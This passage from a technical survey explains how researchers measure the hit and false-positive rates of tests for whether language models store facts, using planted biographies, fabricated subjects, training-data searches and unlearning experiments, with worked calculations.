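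Ranking the right answer first may not show that the model stores the fact if that answer is also the one most closely associated with the subject. "Volvo Buses" is surely more closely associated with "Volvo B58" than any BMW company is, so a probe that detects only association would rank it first even if the weights didn't store that Volvo Buses makes the B58. To check, a tester can keep the subject and the candidates but change the relation. If the probe ranks Honolulu first for where Obama was born and Chicago first for where he taught law, association with his name can't explain both.

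## Error rates measured on facts whose storage is known

Measuring how often a probe is right about storage requires facts whose storage other evidence has already settled. Changing the relation can expose a probe that detects only association, but it doesn't measure this accuracy. Testing the probe on facts that the weights certainly hold gives its *hit rate*, the share of stored facts that it reports as stored. The stored facts it misses are false negatives. Testing it on facts that the weights cannot hold gives its *false-positive rate*, the share of missing facts that it reports as stored.

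An ordinary model trained on web text doesn't come with labels showing which facts it stores. Researchers approximate these labels by planting invented facts in the training text, asking about things the text cannot have mentioned, searching the text when developers publish it, and training models to forget facts they used to state.

### Planted biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated all of the training text themselves. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a unique name, a birth date, one of 200 birthplaces, one of 300 universities, one of 100 majors and one of 263 employers. They drew each of these at random, so nobody could infer a person's employer from her name or degree. A sixth attribute, the city where the person works, follows from the employer. A program then wrote six sentences about each person, one per attribute in a fixed order,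 choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta.

The experiment had three steps.

1. Train a model with 124 million parameters on the biographies alone, and check whether it can continue them.
2. Train it further on questions and answers about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
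3. Ask the same questions about the other half. The model has seen their biographies but no questions about them.

The model learned the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute more than 99% of the time, but it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which came directly after the name in every biography. Larger models, up to 1,350 passes over the text, and many variants of the further training didn't solve the problem.

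Lack of storage capacity doesn't explain the errors. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later part of the same series, estimates that models can store at most 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so this one could store up to about 248 million bits. Each person's birth date takes 16 bits (there are 67,200 possible dates) and their other independent attributes take about 31, so the whole population needs only about 4.7 million.

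Plain questions therefore had a hit rate of about one in ten. The results depended heavily on how the text presented each person. The table gives the share of questions answered, averaged over the six attributes. It also shows how often a probe read the first token of the employer from the model's vector before the biography had given any attribute. Always guessing the most common token would be right 1.5% of the time.

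| Text about each person | Questions answered | Employer read by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | 9.7% | about 2% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled | 4.4% | 21.4% |
| One biography, in five shuffled orders | 70% | 97.0% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% | 5.5% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% | 99.9% |

When each person had one biography with the attributes in a fixed order, the probe's accuracy for the employer stayed near 2% until the token just before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that the model had tied the employer to the earlier attributes rather than to the person's name, as if "born on October 2, 1996" and "MIT" together implied Meta. When the wording and order varied, the person's name was the only reliable clue to the employer, so the model learned that link.

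They also trained a probe on vectors from prompts that contained only the name. Its accuracy closely tracked the share of questions answered. Such a probe is poorly suited to finding recall failures, because it failed in the same cases as the questions. Both tests gave false negatives on facts that the model could complete in their original context.

A test that supplies the original passage would have found nearly all of these facts, which supports the assumption behind Calderon and colleagues' passage test. But Allen-Zhu and Li had the model continue the exact text it had learned, and someone testing a commercial model can't be sure of doing that.

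The 9.7% figure is an extreme case, not an estimate for models trained on the web. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 other people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, though the text about them hadn't changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect. Including the questions about half the people in the original training, instead of training on them afterwards, raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%. So whether a model can state a stored fact depends partly on what it learned about other subjects.

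Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model that fills in blanks, like BERT, on the same data. It answered questions about birth dates and majors well but did poorly on the other attributes. It had learned to predict a hidden word from its most closely related neighbour, such as a city from its state, instead of from the person's name. Some facts that early tests counted as missing from BERT may therefore have been stored in a form that questions couldn't retrieve.

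Later studies have varied the method. *Facts in Stats* (2025) tests each fact with sentence templates that did not appear with that fact in training, so that a memorised sentence doesn't count as flexible recall. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) uses a mathematical model in which frequent facts occur with several phrases for the relation and rare facts with only one.

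A model may not store a fact it was trained on, even when researchers control every training sentence. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) trained models with 35 million parameters on 15,000 invented profiles, a number chosen to resist simple memorisation. After seeing each fact 5,780 times in various paraphrases, the models recalled 83.8% of the facts. The remaining 16% could be missing or merely hard to recall, so a tester who assumed they were all stored could count correct "not stored" results as errors. Testers can avoid this mistake by first checking that the model can complete the training sentence, as Allen-Zhu and Li did.

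The most useful design for calibration tests one model on both facts it was trained on and facts it wasn't. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) continues a model's pretraining on part of an invented dataset and withholds another part, to study whether learning new facts makes a model worse at stating old ones. A tester could run any storage test on both parts, which share the same relations and style of names, and get its hit rate from the trained facts and its false-positive rate from the withheld ones.

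### Facts that the weights cannot hold

A tester who doesn't control the training text can still measure false positives by asking about things that don't exist, but the invented subjects have to look real. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) separates questions about obviously made-up names, such as the capital of "Karvistan", from questions like "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", where only knowledge of the world would reveal the invention. A test that gives no false positives on Karvistan may just be responding to the odd name, and could still credit a model with facts about a plausible but invented treaty. For a similar reason, Gekhman and colleagues took their probe's wrong examples from the model itself instead of fabricating them.

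Real items that a model seems not to know are a poor substitute for fabricated ones. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) pairs obscure real items, such as food additives and civic organisations, with fabricated twins. The real items were screened so that the models showed no detectable knowledge of them. The models then rated both kinds while playing a persona that knows nothing. Ratings averaged 3.37 for the fabricated items and 3.89 for the real ones. Either some stored knowledge had escaped the screening or the real items differed in form, and the study doesn't claim to distinguish these explanations. The paper also notes that the same models were used for screening and testing, so its false-alarm rate applies only to items selected in this way.

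A model can't have stored real events from after its training cutoff, but questions about them differ from other questions in obvious ways. If a tester compares easy questions about older events with questions about recent ones, nearly all the right answers are to the older questions. A probe can separate right from wrong answers just by detecting a recent year in the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks this link by adding obscure questions from before the cutoff, which the model often gets wrong. It also trains a simple classifier, as a baseline, on visible features of the question such as its year, subject area, length and keywords. Only the probe's lead over the best baseline, beyond chance variation, counts as evidence about the model's internal state.

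The tester also needs to know when the model's knowledge ends, which may differ from the date the model gives when asked. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) estimates the end from accuracy on macroeconomic figures, stock prices and policy decisions. It sets a threshold halfway between chance, C ≈ 0.27, and the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020, B:

T = C + ½(B − C)

A model's knowledge ends in the last quarter for which its two-quarter average accuracy stays above the threshold T. If B is 0.67, T is 0.47. A model that scores 0.45 in the next quarter is past this boundary but still well above chance, so it may store some of that quarter's facts. Events from after the developer released the weights are a safer negative control.

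*In-Cell Learning* (2026) includes lottery results in its set of new facts. Each carries about 28 bits, so the chance of guessing one correctly is about one in 290 million. Released models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters scored zero on all 468 probes in the set. Lottery results are well suited to checking that answers haven't leaked into a test, but they can't show how often a model would correctly guess a more predictable fact, such as the birthplace of a Dutch statesman. To measure that, the negative controls have to be as easy to guess as the facts under test.

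The study's invented biographies come closer to facts whose storage is known. A model that has learned which cities, occupations and employers occur in the text, but not which person each belongs to, answers 6.5% of the probes correctly. Recalling 8% of such facts is therefore almost no evidence that a model has stored them, even though a model without that training might score zero.

### Counting mentions in open training data

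For real facts, some developers publish the training text, which testers can search. *LMEnt* (2025) links mentions of people, places and other entities in pretraining data to saved versions of models trained on that data. Its search by entity outperformed searches for exact strings. Exact-string searches can miss facts in texts like the invented biographies, which give the full name once and then use "she". A search for a sentence containing both "Anya Briar Forger" and "Meta" would find nothing.

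A fact's absence from the training text is stronger evidence about whether a model stores it than its presence is. If no document states the fact in any wording or language, and the data used for later training doesn't either, the model can't have learned it from text. It might still infer the fact from others, such as where Oasis first played. Facts about real people that are missing from the training text make better negative controls than invented names, because nothing about the subject looks unusual. But a thorough search is hard, and any mention it misses would make a correct positive result look like a false positive.

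With saved versions of a model, a tester can run the same test on the same fact before and after the model first encounters it. If the test indicates that the earlier version stores the fact, the result is a false positive, because that version had not yet seen the fact. The later version is generally more capable and may guess better, so the tester should also test both versions on a fact that neither has seen.

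A fact's presence in the training data doesn't show that the model stored it. *Facts in Stats* describes an earlier experiment that injected fictional facts during pretraining and tracked their probabilities. Each encounter raised a fact's probability a little, but the gain faded unless the fact came up again. Rohweder and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that how often a subject and object occur together predicts, but doesn't fully explain, which facts a model acquires. Merullo and colleagues used such counts to explain where linear decoders appear, not to measure how often a decoder is wrong. Testers can therefore use mention counts to decide where to look for stored facts, but treating every mentioned fact as stored would make any test's hit rate look too low.

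### Facts a model was trained to forget

A fact that a model used to state was certainly stored at the time. Researchers can train the model to stop stating it, a procedure called unlearning, and then ask whether the weights still hold it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of a counterfactual. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact if the resulting weights would have been no different, apart from random variation in training, had the year been 1949. Formally, with θ for the original weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the answer, the mutual information between the new weights and the answer is zero:

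I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can retrain a large model in a world with a different history, so Deeb and Roger used an indirect test.

1. Choose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divide them into five groups of 157.
2. Train the model to forget all of them, using plain statements.
3. Retrain it on multiple-choice questions about four of the groups, with the right answers.
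4. Test it on the fifth group, which it has not seen since the unlearning.

If accuracy on the fifth group returns, the retraining can't have taught those facts, so the weights must still have held them. Deeb and Roger report the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. They mainly used Llama 3 8B and tested three unlearning methods. The first raises the model's error on the chosen facts while preserving its performance on other text, the second disturbs its internal vectors on related prompts, and the third trains it on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5%.

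Guessing inflates the recovery rate somewhat. With four options, a model that has lost everything still scores 25%. Suppose the original model scores 75% after retraining. A recovery rate of 88% then means that the unlearned model scores 66%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing leaves 50 points for the original model and 41 for the unlearned model, which is a recovery rate of 82%.

Deeb and Roger used randomly generated names and birth years to check that retraining doesn't teach the answers. They retrained a model that had never seen these birth years, and its best score on the fifth group was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. But they picked the best of several settings, and the margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

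The model first had to be taught the same birthdays by fine-tuning. After two of the unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of them, which is close to what guessing would give. Either these methods removed the facts or the retraining failed to bring them back, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and this small flaw was enough to make retraining recover the information.

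Deeb and Roger also built a case where they knew the model still stored the facts. They trained only the first half of Llama's layers on the birthdays until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to forget some of the birthdays and keep others. Accuracy on the forgotten ones fell to 35%, and retraining on part of them brought it back to 83%. Retraining therefore recovered most of the facts that the early layers still held. Deeb and Roger warn that retraining might fail if unlearning had suppressed each fact in a different part of the model, and that their result may not carry over to more natural cases.

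Unlearned models can also help calibrate other tests, because they still store facts they no longer state. Deeb and Roger note that linear probes do badly on models unlearned with the method that disturbs internal vectors, although specially written prompts can still bring the information out. Probes therefore give false negatives on these models. Ordinary recall failures may have quite different causes, though, so a probe that misses deliberately suppressed facts might still detect facts that a model merely fails to recall.

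### Why the rates matter

Suppose a model answers 100 questions wrongly and its weights hold 30 of the facts. A test has a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%. It reports 24 of the 30 stored facts as stored, along with 14 of the 70 missing ones. That makes 38 reports, of which 24 are right, or 63%. More than a third of the apparent recall failures are missing knowledge. In general, if s is the share of the failed facts that are stored, h the hit rate and f the false-positive rate,

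share of reports that are right = hs ÷ (hs + f(1 − s))

The table keeps the same test and varies the number of stored facts.

| Stored facts among 100 failures | Reported as stored | Of which right | Share right | Stored facts among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 4 | 17% | 1 of 77 |
| 10 | 26 | 8 | 31% | 2 of 74 |
| 30 | 38 | 24 | 63% | 6 of 62 |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 of 50 |
| 80 | 68 | 64 | 94% | 16 of 32 |

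The same positive result is weak evidence that a fact is stored if the model stores few of the facts it failed to state, and strong evidence if it stores most of them. Negative results become less reliable as that share rises. In the last row, half the facts that test negative are stored in the weights.

The share probably varies widely between models. By the passage test, 87% of the facts that Gemini-3-Pro couldn't state even with thinking were encoded, compared with 13% for the smallest Gemma 3 model. If the test in the table were used on these failures, 96% of its positive reports would be correct for Gemini and 37% for Gemma. A method that works well on a leading model could therefore mislead a researcher who applies it to a small open one.

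With 30 stored facts, reducing false positives helps more than catching every stored fact. Cutting the false-positive rate from 20% to 5% would raise the share of reports that are correct from 63% to 87%, while raising the hit rate to 100% would raise that share only to 68%.

Suppose a tester reports as stored every fact that the retrained model answers correctly. On Deeb and Roger's birthday facts, the tester would correctly report about 83% of the stored facts but wrongly report up to 31% of the missing ones, mostly because of lucky guesses among four options. If 30 of 100 facts were stored, about 53% of the reports would be right at those rates. The retraining test is much better at showing that a group of facts survived than at identifying which ones did.

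Known error rates can also correct an average. If a test reports a share r of all facts as stored, then r = hs + f(1 − s), and so

s = (r − f) ÷ (h − f)

In the example, r is 0.38, and the formula gives (0.38 − 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3, which is the true share. Nobody has measured f for the passage test, but the formula shows how much it would matter. If half of all missing facts passed by guessing and no stored fact failed, Gemini-3-Pro's 98% would drop only to 96%, because so few facts failed the test. The 76% for the largest Gemma 3 model would drop to 53%. A high guessing rate would thus lower the figures for the strongest models less than those for weaker ones.

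### Which tests have published rates

The table lists the figures closest to error rates. They come from different models and kinds of fact, so they can't be used to rank the tests.

| Test | Stored facts found | Missing facts reported as stored |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 4.4% to 96.6%, depending on the training text | not reported |
| Passage test (Calderon and colleagues) | over 99% of the facts Gemini-3-Pro knew without thinking | not reported |
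| Probe on the subject's vector (Ravfogel and colleagues) | 52% to 71% in a one-layer model | not reported |
| Trained prompts (Zhong and colleagues) | not reported | 19.9% in a BERT with random weights |
| Attribute lens (Hernandez and colleagues) | 54% to 63% | not reported |
| Patch into a second model (Li and colleagues) | 35% | 37% |
| Retraining on other facts (Deeb and Roger) | 83% | up to 31% |

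The studies give neither error rate for the first-token cue or for ranking candidate answers with a probe. Calderon and colleagues did check stability, and found that with eight replies per question, resampling changed the share of facts that passed by at most about half a percentage point. This doesn't rule out guessing, because a model that repeats the same guesses would give equally stable results.

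Most of the hit rates come from facts that the model could state, which are probably the easiest to find. The main exceptions are Deeb and Roger's suppressed birthdays and Gottesman and Geva's patch inside LLaMA2, which brought back facts that further training had made the model stop stating. In the invented biographies, the probe read nearly every employer where questioning the model worked well, but almost none where it failed, so a hit rate measured on facts a model can state can be far too high for facts it can't.

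Allen-Zhu and Li's model with one biography per person would be a good place to measure the missing rates. It holds hundreds of thousands of facts that it can complete but can't give in answer to a question, so a tester could run the cue, the patch and the ranking on those facts and count how many each one finds. The biographies use only 100,000 of the 160 million possible names. The unused names would serve as negative controls of the same kind, and because the attributes are random, a test could get them right only by luck.
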